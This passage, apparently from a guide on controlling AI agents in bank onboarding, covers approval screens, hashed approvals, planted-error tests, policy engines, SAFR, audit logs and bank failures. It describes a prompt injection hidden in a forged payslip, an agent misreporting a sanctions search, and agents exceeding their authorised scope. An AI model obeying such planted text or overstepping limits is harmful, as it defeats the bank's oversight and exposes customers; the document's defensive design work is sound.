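The screen should group warnings by cause, put the most serious first and leave out actions that a hard block has already stopped. In the Citigroup case, hundreds of messages about individual orders had one cause, which the screen could have shown in a single line. The officer should have to resolve each serious warning separately, with no button that dismisses them all. If a type of file regularly produces a dozen serious warnings, the bank should reconsider the warnings or not let the agent handle such files.

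Fewer requests should reach the officer. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a gate that first blocks whatever a rule forbids, then approves whatever a rule allows, and sends only the rest to a person. They present it as a remedy for approval fatigue but do not test it. The difference between Anthropic's rejection rates for plans and for single commands also suggests that asking for fewer approvals helps. An officer who approves one complete proposal, with its payment limit and risk rating, is likely to be more attentive than one who confirms each field in turn.

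### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

Once an officer has read the agent's recommendation, such as "approve, low risk", she may look for reasons to agree with it. For the most serious cases, the software can hide the recommendation until she has read the evidence and recorded a provisional decision. If her decision differs from the recommendation, she must explain which she prefers and why, or pass the case to a colleague.

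The Citigroup trader's discovery of the error shows why an independent expectation is useful. The trader opened a separate risk system expecting a long position of about $1.1 billion, which would have gained if the market rose, but it showed a short position of $800 million that was growing fast. That conflict led the trader back to the order. The earlier check had also compared a figure with an expectation, but the figure came from the same faulty screen. An officer's provisional decision will likewise be of little use if she bases it on the agent's summary.

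If this method adds ten minutes to each of the 200 complex files, the bank would need about 33 more staff hours a day, or six more officers. Using it only for 20 files, such as dismissed sanctions matches and refusals that rest on judgement, would add a little over three hours a day. The bank could also use it on a random sample of other files to measure how often the officer and the agent disagree before either influences the other.

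A provisional decision protects the officer from the agent's influence, but her own preferences can still bias it. In the JRC experiment, participants' preferences affected their choices whether or not they had AI advice.

### Approving one exact action

Human approval is a weak check if the action can change afterwards. For example, an officer might approve Maria Keller's account with a £500 limit, and the agent might then read a new message from the applicant and raise the limit to £5,000. If the system has recorded only that "application 4471 is approved", it will open the account with the higher limit.

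The remedy is to tie the approval to a fingerprint of the action:

1. The software assembles the full request, including the type of action, the applicant, the amounts, the versions of the documents and the result of the sanctions search.
2. It calculates a *hash* of the request, a short code that will almost certainly be different if anyone changes a single character.
3. When the officer approves, the system stores the hash with her name and the time.
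4. Just before the action takes effect, software outside the agent calculates the hash again from the request it is about to carry out.
5. If the codes match, the action goes ahead. If they differ, the approval is void and the request returns to the officer, with the change marked.

The hash detects changes only in the information the bank includes in it. If the bank leaves out the sanctions result, a new match that appears overnight will not void yesterday's approval. Including every detail would add to the officer's workload, because even a corrected spelling in an internal note would send the file back. The bank should therefore list the facts on which each type of decision depends and include all of them in the hash. It should also rerun checks that can go out of date, such as sanctions screening, before the action takes effect.

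Each approval should expire after a set time. It should also work only once, so that an agent cannot reuse it to raise a payment limit several times. If the officer approves a plan with several actions, the approval should cover the actions exactly as listed, and any action the agent adds later should need a new approval.

### Time, competence and the power to refuse

The self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in the United States, in 2018 alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision, according to The Parliament Magazine. The car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes, long enough for the operator to stop supervising it properly. A person who takes over at the last moment has formal control but cannot use it. An officer with two and a half minutes for a complex file has a milder version of the same problem, which is another reason to cap her workload.

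Officers need to know how the software behaves as well as the rules on money laundering. The three people who handled the Revlon payment had experience with loans but did not understand which software fields controlled the money. Officers should practise on the agent's typical mistakes. Where two people must approve, they should work from different sources, so one could read the agent's file while the other looks the company up directly in the public register.

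The reviewer must also be free to refuse, which is part of what makes her involvement meaningful in law. A formal power to refuse is weak if approving takes one click and refusing takes a page of explanation, or if her manager counts only the files she completes. The bank can ask for a short reason for approvals and refusals alike, and leave refused proposals out of any speed target.

In the JRC's follow-up interviews, participants saw themselves as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. A bank should therefore write down which findings justify stopping an account opening and which don't, and show officers how their past cases turned out. It should also compare overrides across groups of applicants, since an officer who often rejects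 the agent's proposals for foreign applicants may be introducing a bias the agent did not have.

### Testing the gate with planted errors

The direct way to measure a catch rate is to give officers cases with known errors and count how many they stop. Airports test X-ray screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to scans of passengers' bags. At the invented bank, a tester could copy a closed file, replace the personal details with fictitious ones and add a mistake the agent has made before, such as dismissing a sanctions match based on the wrong birth date.

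The planted file must look ordinary, so it should enter the queue in the usual way and at varying times. The software must prevent the action from taking effect, whatever the officer clicks, and must never send the invented details to outside databases. Officers should know that the bank runs such tests but not which files are tests. The bank should tell them the result soon afterwards, to give them the feedback that the JRC's participants lacked.

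Planting four errors a day among the 200 complex files would cost about £240 in review time. If officers caught 30 of the first 50 planted errors, the measured catch rate would be 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%. A 60% catch rate over 200 errors, which would take 50 working days, would narrow that range to between 53% and 67%. Measuring each officer separately takes much longer, so the bank will usually have a reliable catch rate for the team before it has one for any individual officer.

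The kinds of errors planted matter as much as their number. Anthropic's vendor planted a clearly dangerous command, and catch rates for subtle mistakes could be even lower. A bank that plants only expired passports won't learn whether officers notice other problems. It should report results separately for obvious errors, subtle errors and errors that no one could detect from the file, since the last kind requires better evidence rather than better reviewing. It should also compare catch rates early in a shift with those after the fiftieth file, and use the difference to decide how long reviewing sessions should last.

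Time per case is easier to collect, because the system already records it. If a careful colleague needs at least eight minutes to read a certain kind of file, approvals in under two minutes should be checked. Long times are weak evidence of careful review, because the officer may have left the file open while doing something else. The bank can test whether speed matters by comparing how often officers catch planted errors in files they handle quickly and in files they handle slowly.

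### What a 1% overturn rate can mean

The *overturn rate* is the share of the agent's proposals that reviewers stop or change. In the symbols of the cost formula, it equals p × d + (1 − p) × f, where the first term is the errors that reviewers catch and the second is the correct actions that they block by mistake. Banks can calculate the rate from ordinary records, but it doesn't prove that the agent is good, because very different combinations of p, d and f can give the same rate, as three invented sets of 1,000 proposals show.

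| | Good agent, attentive reviewer | Poor agent, inattentive reviewer | Poor agent, mistaken reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 11 | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong proposals stopped | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Correct proposals blocked | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Overturn rate | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Catch rate | 91% | 10% | 0% |
| Wrong proposals that take effect | 1 | 90 | 100 |

Planted errors help tell these cases apart. If officers catch 45 of 50 planted errors, a low overturn rate is good evidence that the agent makes few mistakes of that kind. If they catch only five, their catch rate is 10%, so ten genuine errors stopped would imply about 100 in total. This estimate holds only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. To find the mistaken reviewer in the last column, the bank also needs a second officer to examine a sample of overturned proposals without knowing what the first decided.

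A rising overturn rate is equally ambiguous, because the agent may have got worse after a model update or the officers may have improved after training. A bank that rewards a low rate will encourage officers to approve more, while requiring a minimum number of overturns will encourage them to block good customers.

If officers catch too few of the planted errors, the bank should first block errors that follow a simple pattern automatically, then reduce the number of files officers review, improve the review screen and test again. If officers still miss most of the planted errors, the bank should not count their approval as a safeguard. Where the law allows, it can stop requiring approval for actions that other limits make safe. For high-risk actions such as dismissing a sanctions match, staff should do the work instead of the agent until the bank has a check that catches the errors.

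## Building automated approval that enforces limits

Sending officers fewer files helps only if a reliable process approves the rest. At the hypothetical bank, software would approve most of the 800 routine applications a day. The agent's own assessment that an application is harmless can't count as approval, for the same reason that a maker can't check her own work.

### Why the agent cannot approve its own actions

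An agent can misread an instruction. For example, if a bank's manual allows an account to be opened once an employer has confirmed the applicant's job, the agent may treat the bank's unanswered letter to the employer as confirmation.

*Prompt injection* can also mislead the agent. An outsider plants text in material the model reads, and the model treats that text as an instruction. For example, a forged payslip could state, in white letters on a white page, that the bank has already verified the applicant and that her payment limit is £10,000. An officer would not see this line, but the agent would read it along with the salary.

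An agent can exceed its scope without being tricked, because a forbidden step may be the quickest way to finish a task. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

The bank can write "never set a limit above £500" into the agent's instructions, and the agent will usually comply. But the model receives both that instruction and the line on the payslip as text, so it may follow the payslip instead. A policy engine compares the requested £10,000 with the £500 maximum and rejects the request, whatever is written on the payslip.

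The agent's requests also have to go through the policy engine to reach the account system. If the agent holds a password for the account system, it can open the account without the engine's approval. Agent Baseline's *The Secure Software Factory* (2026), a design for agents that write and deploy software, separates three jobs: the agent proposes, policy authorises, and infrastructure enforces. In onboarding, the account system enforces the engine's decisions by accepting requests only from the engine.

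### One application through SAFR

Singapore's regulator MAS and eight companies, including HSBC, JPMorganChase, OCBC and Visa, published a design for such a check in finance on 3 July 2026, in the white paper *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). "Runtime" is the moment when an agent tries to act, as opposed to earlier testing. According to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*, Singapore has moved further toward a concrete technical answer than most other regulators.

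SAFR is not supervisory guidance, and the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) points out that it neither sets nor anticipates supervisory expectations. Charltons Quantum's *MAS and Industry Publish SAFR White Paper Setting Runtime Safeguards* still advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about it. It bases this prediction on earlier voluntary MAS frameworks on AI, which came to shape the regulator's conversations with firms. For now, a Singapore bank answers to MAS under the October guidelines on AI risk and could use SAFR as one way to meet them.

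Suppose the agent has finished the file on Maria Keller, the applicant from the earlier approval screen, and proposes a current account with a £500 limit on outgoing payments. The rules in this example are the invented bank's, because SAFR leaves each institution to write its own.

The agent submits a *governance envelope* instead of opening the account itself. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes the envelope as a single structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. The envelope includes an action trace, which lists the tools the agent called, the data it retrieved and the checks it performed.

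The *agent identity* check comes first. Software looks the agent up in a register and confirms that the request came from it. If the request came from the bank's customer-service agent, which isn't authorised to open accounts, the check would reject it. A valid identity shows only which agent sent the request, so an agent misled by a forged payslip will still pass.

Applicants may also send their own agents, which are not in the bank's register. Chia Der Jiun, who heads MAS, said in November 2026 that banks cannot tell whether such an agent has the customer's full authority or is following her instructions. The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details* reports that the next phase of SAFR will include a common "know your agent" protocol to give banks that information.

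The *controls repository* holds the bank's rules, which come from law, internal policy, product terms and any mandate the user has given. For Keller's opening it returns five rules: she must be an adult, she must live in the country, the identity service must have verified her, the sanctions system must report no match, and the limit must be no higher than £500. Software can check each of these with a yes or a no. SAFR also provides for controls on the agent's own work, such as checking whether the evidence supports the proposal. *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) notes that these controls often yield only a probability.

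The *disposition engine* then applies the controls and assigns one of four outcomes. Boksic lists five factors that calibrate it: reversibility, financial size, severity for the customer, regulatory sensitivity and novelty. Most of these resemble the risk factors in "Sorting an agent's actions by risk", so a bank that has classified its actions has already done much of the work needed to calibrate the engine.

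| Outcome | What happens to the request | When Keller's application would get it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-execute | It takes effect at once | Every rule passes |
| Observe | It takes effect, with a flag for monitoring | Every rule passes, but the bank has never seen her employer before |
| Escalate | It waits for an officer | Two of her documents give different addresses |
| Deny | It does not take effect | The agent asks for a £5,000 limit, which it may never set |

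"Observe" lets an action go straight through with a flag, so Keller could spend money before anyone looks at the flag. It suits actions that the bank can repair afterwards. "Deny" applies to the agent's request, not to the customer. If the bank's software turned each denied request into a refusal letter, applicants would be refused accounts because of the agent's mistakes, and the bank would be making adverse decisions without the checks that refusals need.

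In most firms today, according to the white paper Boksic quotes, escalation consists of "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", with no deadline and no audit record. At the invented bank, an escalated request should have a deadline and stay blocked if the deadline passes. Otherwise, when the queue is long, actions would go ahead unless a reviewer cancelled them in time.

The last component, the *audit log*, stores every decision, including denials, in a form that reveals tampering. "Recording each action so that it can be audited" covers what the log should contain.

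### What the checkpoint can miss

The agent fills in the envelope, so the information in it can be false. A skilful prompt injection could make the agent report a sanctions search that never took place, with every field consistent with the others. According to Boksic, the white paper raises this problem. He proposes keeping an independent record of the traffic between systems, which is sound even though his company, Treblle, sells that service. The screening system should send Keller's sanctions result directly to the policy engine, which should ignore any version of that result in the envelope.

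How the bank installs the checkpoint affects this risk. Fintech News Singapore describes native integration, in which the agent produces a governance record before each action, and a gateway, in which software intercepts the calls that an existing agent sends to other systems. Native integration gives the engine the agent's reasons, but a badly built agent might act without producing a record. A gateway catches every call that passes through it, though the call alone may not show why the agent wants to open the account. A bank can combine the two by having the agent produce the record and the gateway block any call that arrives without one.

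Even a perfect checkpoint enforces only the rules the bank has written. If Keller's payslip is a good forgery, the application may pass every rule and the account will still be wrong. SAFR is therefore most useful for enforcing limits that software can state exactly, such as amounts and permissions, and much less useful for judging whether an applicant is honest.

Outsiders also need to know the limits. Hsu and colleagues argue that outside parties cannot inspect the limits that runtime controls enforce unless there is a published statement of the agent's permitted scope, and that nothing enforces the statement without those controls. An auditor at the invented bank would want a page listing what the agent may do and a test showing that the engine blocks everything else.

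*Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that companies have tried SAFR in payments and treasury work, compliance reviews and client advice. These trials show that a checkpoint can fit into a working process, but not how many wrong actions it stops. Bryan Keasberry of the compliance software company Fenergo says in The Business Times' *How banks in Singapore put agentic AI to work* that many banks still run AI pilots in controlled environments. He sees a bigger challenge in work whose results affect customers' risk ratings or due diligence. Onboarding fits that description. Banks can at least experiment cheaply, because MAS has released an open-source version of SAFR through its Future of Finance Institute, according to *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* (Tan, 2026).

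### Limits on access, amounts and numbers

A policy engine can contain a bad rule, so the bank needs other limits that hold when the engine is wrong. Huang and Zhou describe nested containment, in which each layer restricts the one inside it. The innermost layer is the isolated environment where the agent's code runs, and the outer layers include rate limits and budget caps. They cite OpenAI's programming tool Codex CLI, which can run in a fully automatic mode because its isolated environment limits the damage it can do. Tighter containment makes an agent less useful, and they say the central challenge is finding the tightest limits that still let the agent finish its task.

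*Least privilege* means giving the agent only the access its task requires. Singapore's IMDA similarly advises firms to limit what an agent can do when they design it. Keller's agent needs to read her file and send her a request for documents. It doesn't need to read existing customers' files, and it should lose access to Keller's file once the application closes. With these limits, a prompt injection can't make the agent email a list of customers to a stranger, because the agent can't access that list.

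Caps on value limit the loss from a wrong approval. With a £500 limit on each new account, the bank would risk at most £400,000 in outgoing payments from a day's 800 routine applicants, even if all of them were fraudsters. But Keller, who earns £2,900 a month, will want a higher limit to pay her rent. Raising the limit is a high-risk action that needs an officer's approval, so if every new customer asks for an increase within a month, the bank has only postponed its 800 daily reviews. The delay still helps, because the officer can then see whether a salary arrived from the employer on the payslip.

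Volume caps catch faults that look harmless one case at a time. A cap of 1,000 account openings a day would stop an agent that opened accounts in a loop, but it would not catch 30 accounts at one address. Caps on groups of similar applications work better. They send an officer any application after the second from the same address, telephone or device, or after the twentieth that day with a newly issued type of identity card.

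Software that handles many requests at once can miscount them. Suppose the cap is 100 account openings an hour and 99 have gone through. If two requests arrive together, the software can check both against a count of 99 and approve both, which makes 101. *Context Is Not Authority* (2026), a design for agents in financial markets, puts a reservation step before the final authorisation and a reconciliation after the action. The invented bank can use the same order. Its engine reserves a place under the cap, approves the opening only if the reservation succeeds, and afterwards compares the number of places used with the number of accounts that exist. A mismatch means that something opened an account without permission or that an approved opening failed.

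### Rule changes, delays and missing answers

The engine has to apply the current rules. If the bank lowers the starting limit from £500 to £300 on Monday and one of its servers still uses Friday's rules, customers whose requests go to that server will get £500. Every server should report which version of the rules it is using, and the engine should stop approving when the versions differ. The engine should also recheck any account opening that was approved under the old rules but not yet carried out.

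New rules should be tested as carefully as new code. *Context Is Not Authority* describes a process in which a policy that starts as a conversation becomes a fixed, machine-readable rule, then passes validation and a set of test cases. The rule next runs in *shadow mode*, where it evaluates real cases without affecting them, before it takes effect with a way to roll it back. For example, a week in shadow mode would show the invented bank that a new address rule sends officers 300 applications a day instead of the expected 30.

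A delay before an irreversible step allows time for further checks. Keller's account can open on Saturday night, with outgoing payments starting 24 hours later. In the meantime, the bank can repeat the sanctions search and compare her application with others that arrived the same day. The delay is useful only if the bank completes these checks, so payments should not start until they have finished, however long that takes.

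Each action also needs a reversal procedure that the bank has written and tested beforehand. To reverse Keller's account opening, the bank must close the account and may also have to return her money, correct her identity record and notify any outside database that received her details. After a fault, the bank will need to reverse a group of cases, such as every account opened with a misread identity card, so it must be able to list them. A person should decide on reversals that affect customers who have started using their accounts.

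A *stop control* halts the agent's actions from outside. It has to cover requests that the engine has approved but the account system has not yet carried out, since stopping only the agent would let those finish. It should work for one type of action at a time, so that staff can halt account openings without halting document requests and will not hesitate to use it. Any officer should be able to use it, but only a named manager should be able to restart the agent's actions. If the 800 routine applications arrive evenly over 24 hours, a stop that takes 45 minutes to work lets through about 25 more accounts.

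Vendors now sell controls for agents. In May 2026 Fiserv, which supplies banks with core software, launched a system for running agents with built-in kill switches, human approval and audit trails. Two institutions were testing it by August, according to PYMNTS. A bank using such a system should still measure for itself how long the kill switch takes to stop an agent on a busy day.

Finally, the engine should *fail closed*, meaning that no action takes effect when a required check returns no result. Citigroup's trading system did the opposite in 2022 when a price was missing. If the sanctions service goes down for an hour, Keller's application should wait until it returns. Escalating everything instead would give officers many routine files that they could not check properly, because they would not have the search result either.

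### A second model as the approver

Written rules are consistent, staff can test them in advance, and each rejection can be traced to the rule that was broken. However, they miss cases their writers did not foresee. No list of rules will cover every way a payslip can look odd, but a second language model might flag one where the tax does not fit the salary. This makes a second model appealing as the approver, and the success of Anthropic's classifier against planted commands gives the idea some support.

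That success may not carry over to errors an agent makes by itself, because a bank needs the second model to catch cases that have already fooled the first. Two models trained on similar data may misread the same new identity card. If both read the forged payslip, its hidden line can mislead both.

At an illustrative error rate of 0.5%, the agent makes four wrong proposals a day among the 800 routine files. A second model that independently caught 90% of them would miss 0.4 a day, or two in a working week. If half of the errors instead had causes common to both models, and the second model caught only 10% of those, it would miss 1.8 of the two shared errors and 0.2 of the other two. Two accounts would then be opened in error every day. The second model's overall catch rate would be 50% rather than 90%, although its score on an ordinary test might be the same.

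Choosing a model from another company may reduce the overlap, but the bank has to measure it. The right test set is the agent's own past mistakes, mixed with correct files. A supplier's test on planted errors will probably overstate the product's performance.

A second model is more useful when it checks outside information than when it only rereads the same documents. Huang and Zhou cite research showing that language models cannot reliably correct themselves without external feedback, and that critics that use tools do better than models that only reread their own work. At the bank, the second model could look up Keller's employer in the company register or compare her payslip with others from the same employer. It should not see the agent's argument for opening the account, because that might bias its decision. It should also treat any instruction inside a document as a warning sign.

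The safest division of labour lets the second model tighten the outcome but never loosen it. It can turn an auto-execute into an escalation but cannot lift a cap or overturn a denial, so its mistakes take up officers' time without removing a safeguard. If it wrongly escalates 2% of the 800 daily files, officers do 16 extra reviews a day, which take a little over three hours at twelve minutes each. Under these terms even the model with a 50% catch rate is worth considering, because it prevents two errors a day that the rules would have let through. At the illustrative £2,000 per wrong account, that saves £4,000 a day, far more than the cost of three hours of review.

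### Knight Capital: 45 minutes without a hard limit

In the next three cases, automated systems that did not use language models caused trouble by repeatedly doing the wrong thing, with nothing to stop them.

In July 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one of the eight. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. When trading opened on 1 August, the setting switched on the old function on the eighth server, which did not detect that customers' orders were already complete and kept sending more.

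According to the SEC's October 2013 order, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks within about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million and later paid a $12 million penalty.

Knight had no automatic stop tied to the firm's exposure. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions piled up, but had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. It also had no control that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones, which would have exposed the fault within seconds. Before the market opened, the system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

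Its attempt to reverse the update made matters worse. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then started running the old function too. A bank that has never rehearsed its reversal procedure could make a similar mistake with its policy engine by rolling back to a version that no longer works with the rest of the system.

### Monzo: a ban that the sign-up system did not enforce

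Monzo, a British app-based bank, grew roughly tenfold between 2018 and 2022. The FCA found in its July 2025 final notice that the bank's controls against financial crime, including those at sign-up, were inadequate from October 2018 to August 2020. Monzo had accepted customers who gave well-known London landmarks as their home address. The missing limit was a plausibility check that would have compared each address with a list of places where nobody can live, or counted how many customers gave the same address.

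The second failure is more relevant to agents. In August 2020 the FCA required Monzo to stop opening accounts for high-risk customers, but Monzo signed up more than 34,000 of them between then and June 2022. The FCA fined it £21.1 million for both sets of failings.

A restriction like this needs a check that no account opening can bypass, and the check needs a reliable way to recognise high-risk customers. Even a correctly written rule will fail if the risk rating is wrong or arrives after the account has opened. The invented bank's engine should therefore refuse to open any account without a completed rating, and staff should check each week whether it has opened an account for any customer in a forbidden category.

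### Starling: a sanctions check against part of the list

Starling, another British app-based bank, did have automated sanctions screening. In January 2023 it discovered that since 2017 the system had compared customers with only a fraction of the names on the sanctions list, according to the FCA's final notice of September 2024. Over that period the bank grew from about 43,000 customers to more than three million. Like Monzo, it had also agreed to stop taking on high-risk customers and then opened more than 54,000 accounts for them between September 2021 and November 2023. The FCA fined Starling £29 million.

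Starling had no test of whether its screening was complete. The fault was in the data behind the screening result, so a policy engine would not have helped. It would have queried the screening system, received "no match" and correctly applied its rule. Officers would not have helped much either, since they would have seen the same result.

Two easy tests would probably have revealed the problem within a day. The bank could have compared the number of names in its screening system with the number on the official list, and it could have submitted fictitious applicants with the names of sanctioned people from different parts of that list. Knight's fault was obvious because the firm was losing about $10 million a minute, but a missed sanctions match costs the bank nothing until somebody finds it, so the bank has to test for missed matches.

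### Rules for the 800 routine applications

The hypothetical bank could start with the following rules at its London branch, where software can legally open most accounts. The numbers are illustrative.

1. The agent proposes. Only the account system can open an account, and only when the policy engine has approved that exact request.
2. Software may open a plain current account without credit for an adult who lives in the country. Everything else goes to an officer.
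3. The identity service, the sanctions system and the address check must each have passed the applicant within the last 24 hours, and must report to the engine directly. If one of them gives no answer, the application waits.
4. No account opens without a completed risk rating, and none opens for a category of customer that the bank has agreed not to accept.
5. Outgoing payments start after 24 hours and a second sanctions search, with a limit of £500 in total. An officer approves anything higher.
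6. The third application from one address, telephone or device goes to an officer. So does every application after the first 20 in a day that use a new type of document.
7. Openings stop by themselves at 100 in an hour or 900 in a day.
8. A second model may send an application to an officer. It may not approve one.
9. When the engine denies a request, the software sends the customer no refusal. An officer looks at the file.
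10. Any officer can stop all openings at once. A named manager restarts them after finding the cause.
11. Every morning, staff submit test applications in the names of sanctioned people. If one passes, openings stop.

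## Recording each action so that it can be audited

Suppose that three years later, Maria Keller's account is found to have received the proceeds of a fraud, and a supervisor asks the example bank why it opened the account. By then the bank may have replaced the model and rewritten its rules, and the officers on duty may have left. It has to answer from its *audit record*, the evidence it stored at the time. The record should show what the agent proposed and on what facts, which version of the rules applied, who or what approved the action and with what authority, and what happened next.

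Most software already writes logs, but engineers design them for finding faults. A debugging log might show that the account service answered in 340 milliseconds without an error, but omit Keller's name, her sanctions result and her £500 limit, which an auditor would need. Guda and colleagues, who deployed agents for KYC checks on a consumer-credit product, found that no agent framework produced an adequate record of each decision without extra software.

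*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) lists the fields that compliance guides call for: the agent's identity, the person who authorised the action, the data used and their sensitivity, the operation, the result of the policy check, and a timestamp that reveals tampering. The system should write each entry when the event happens, because a summary written at the end can leave out failed attempts.

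An audit record also needs the exact values used in each action. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that a draft internet standard for agent identity requires logs to include the requested action but does not require details such as its recipient. A bank that kept only this minimum might record that an agent had set a payment limit, but not whether the limit was £500 or £50,000.

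Zhao suggests working backwards from the claims a firm makes about its agents. Before anyone opens a log, the firm should fix the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The invented bank might claim that an officer approved every refusal in March. One refusal with no matching entry in a complete approvals log would disprove the claim. Proving it is much harder because the bank must show that it has found every March refusal and match each one to an approval. If part of the approvals log is missing, the verdict on the affected refusals is "undecidable", and Zhao says the auditor should report the lost log as a separate failure.

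### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging only for high-risk systems, so the requirement may not apply to an agent that opens plain current accounts. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify risks and monitor the system in use. It lists specific entries only for remote biometric identification, including the reference database searched. Banks should likewise record the list searched in each sanctions check, because an entry giving the number of names searched could have exposed Starling's incomplete list.

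artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 19* requires providers, the firms that develop a system, to keep the logs they control for at least six months, starting on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the firms that use it. Financial institutions must keep these logs with the documents that financial services law already requires, so six months will rarely be the period that matters to a bank. Technical standards for the logs are unfinished. Zhao reports that in September 2026 the international standard was a final draft and the European one was awaiting approval.

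Anti-money-laundering law sets longer periods. Under the EU's AML Regulation, a bank must keep the evidence of its customer checks for five years after the relationship ends or after it refuses the applicant. It must then delete the personal data unless another law requires it to keep them. If Keller remains a customer for 20 years, the bank must keep the evidence for 25 years. American banks must also keep a customer's identifying information for five years after the account closes.

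Under SEC Rule 17a-4, US brokers must keep basic account records for six years after the account closes. They must also either store electronic records where nobody can overwrite them or keep an audit trail from which they can recreate the original after any change.

Regulation B, which implements the US law against credit discrimination, has the greatest effect on what the record must contain. A lender that refuses credit must give its principal reasons, and these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The US consumer finance regulator said in 2023 that a lender using AI may not pick a reason from the sample form unless it is the real one. The regulator withdrew that guidance in May 2025, but Guda and colleagues note that the requirement is in the regulation and that amendments in 2026 left it unchanged. A lender therefore needs to record the factors when it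 makes the decision. Regulation B covers an application for an overdraft, but not a current account without credit.

### A lender that put one case number on every step

The lender that Guda and colleagues describe previously combined rules with manual review, handling about 100 cases a day and taking a median of two to three days per case. Reviewers worked across several systems and left unstructured notes, so for some cases nobody could later establish which factors had led to a refusal.

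In the new system, one agent directs others through a fixed sequence. The other agents verify identity documents, fetch credit-bureau data, check which payment policy applies and determine whether the applicant needs further verification. The directing agent then recommends passing, referring or rejecting the applicant and gives its reasons. About four in five cases finished on the same day, and people completed the rest within a week.

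Guda and colleagues report on their own deployment. The lender's records are confidential, and the paper gives no error rate. The speeds are also hard to compare, because the old figure is a median for all cases and the new one is the share of cases simple enough to automate. A referred case may take longer than the old median.

The paper condenses the lender's obligations into five *control invariants*, conditions that must hold in every case:

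1. Every tool call, policy lookup, model call and decision carries the same case number.
2. An agent can use only the tools allowed for its role and task.
3. Any step that depends on a policy uses the version that is approved and in force.
4. The model receives only extracted fields, from which software has removed personal identifying data.
5. From the case number alone, staff can recover the tools, policy, redaction and factors behind the decision.

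In the published design, each step adds a numbered entry to the chain of events for its case. The software records a tool call before making it and again when the result arrives, so if it crashes in between, the log shows a call without a result. The case number also limits how much an auditor has to search. If each of the invented bank's 1,000 daily applications produced 20 entries, the log would grow by 7.3 million entries a year, but an auditor examining Keller's application would need only 20 of them.

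The design also includes a reconstruction test. Before a decision becomes final, software fetches all the entries for the case and tries to rebuild the basis of the decision. The test fails if a sequence number is missing or a model call has no evidence of redaction. If the policy, the decision or the tool results are missing, the record counts as incomplete. In either situation a person takes over the case, so the lender discovers a gap before the customer receives a letter. Guda and colleagues give no production results for this automatic test, and their published software runs on synthetic data. They do report that internal auditors could reconstruct the full chain of tool calls for any case once every call carried the case number.

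### What the proof leaves open

Guda and colleagues prove that the test passes a case exactly when all five conditions hold. The proof assumes that every tool call and model call goes through the control point, that the log entries contain every field the test needs, and that nobody can alter the log. It also assumes that permissions, policy labels and redaction software are correct, and that the software handling personal data runs in a permitted location.

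The first assumption is the most fragile. If a script queries the credit bureau directly, the log receives no entry for the query. Because the log numbers only the entries it receives, the numbering shows no gap, and the case can pass. Guda and colleagues call this kind of bypass the dominant practical failure. They also acknowledge that a complete record can contain a wrong decision. The proof establishes that the test checks what it is meant to check, but testing and inspection are needed to determine whether a particular lender's system meets the assumptions.

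Checking that the agents followed an approved policy would probably not have caught one of the lender's own failures. Its compliance team had dropped the extra verification step for applicants above a certain credit score. The new policy reached the system automatically, but a person had to approve it before the agents could use it. Until then, the agents followed the old version, which was still marked as approved, and demanded extra verification from customers who no longer needed it. The lender's monitoring missed the problem, but internal auditors found it.

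The paper is inconsistent about the sign-off step. In one place it attributes the failure to a delay in sign-off, but in another it describes sign-off as the later remedy. The proposed fix is to send affected cases to a person whenever a newer policy is waiting for approval. At the invented bank, officers would then receive 1,000 files a day if a policy change affected every applicant, so the bank would need to complete the sign-off within hours.

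The lender's second problem was that its first tool logs contained no case numbers, so auditors could not match them to decisions. The team had to change every tool to accept and pass on the number, then retest each one. A bank can avoid this work by making the case number a requirement before it builds or buys a tool.

The third problem was that about one in nine applicants had only one working contact channel, usually because they had lost access to an old email address. The product required two-factor authentication, so they never entered the system. Including them lowers the same-day share from about 80% to about 71%. They also never received a case number, so even a perfect record of every case would omit them. A bank should count the people who drop out before a case opens.

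### What a hash chain can prove

With append-only storage, software can add entries but cannot change or delete them. An administrator can often override this restriction, so many designs add a *hash chain*, which makes changes detectable. It uses the same kind of hash that ties an officer's approval to one exact request. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling agents, the software calculates each entry's hash from its contents, its sequence number and the hash of the previous entry. The opening of Keller's account might produce this chain, with invented and shortened hashes:

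| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent proposes account for application 4471, limit £500 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Policy engine approves under rules version 12 | 7c1e | b402 |
| 3 | Account system opens the account | b402 | 95da |

Suppose someone later changes £500 to £5,000 in entry 1. The entry's contents no longer produce its recorded hash, 7c1e, so a check fails. If the person also replaces 7c1e with the correct new hash, entry 2 still contains the old one. To hide the change, they would have to recalculate the hash of every later entry.

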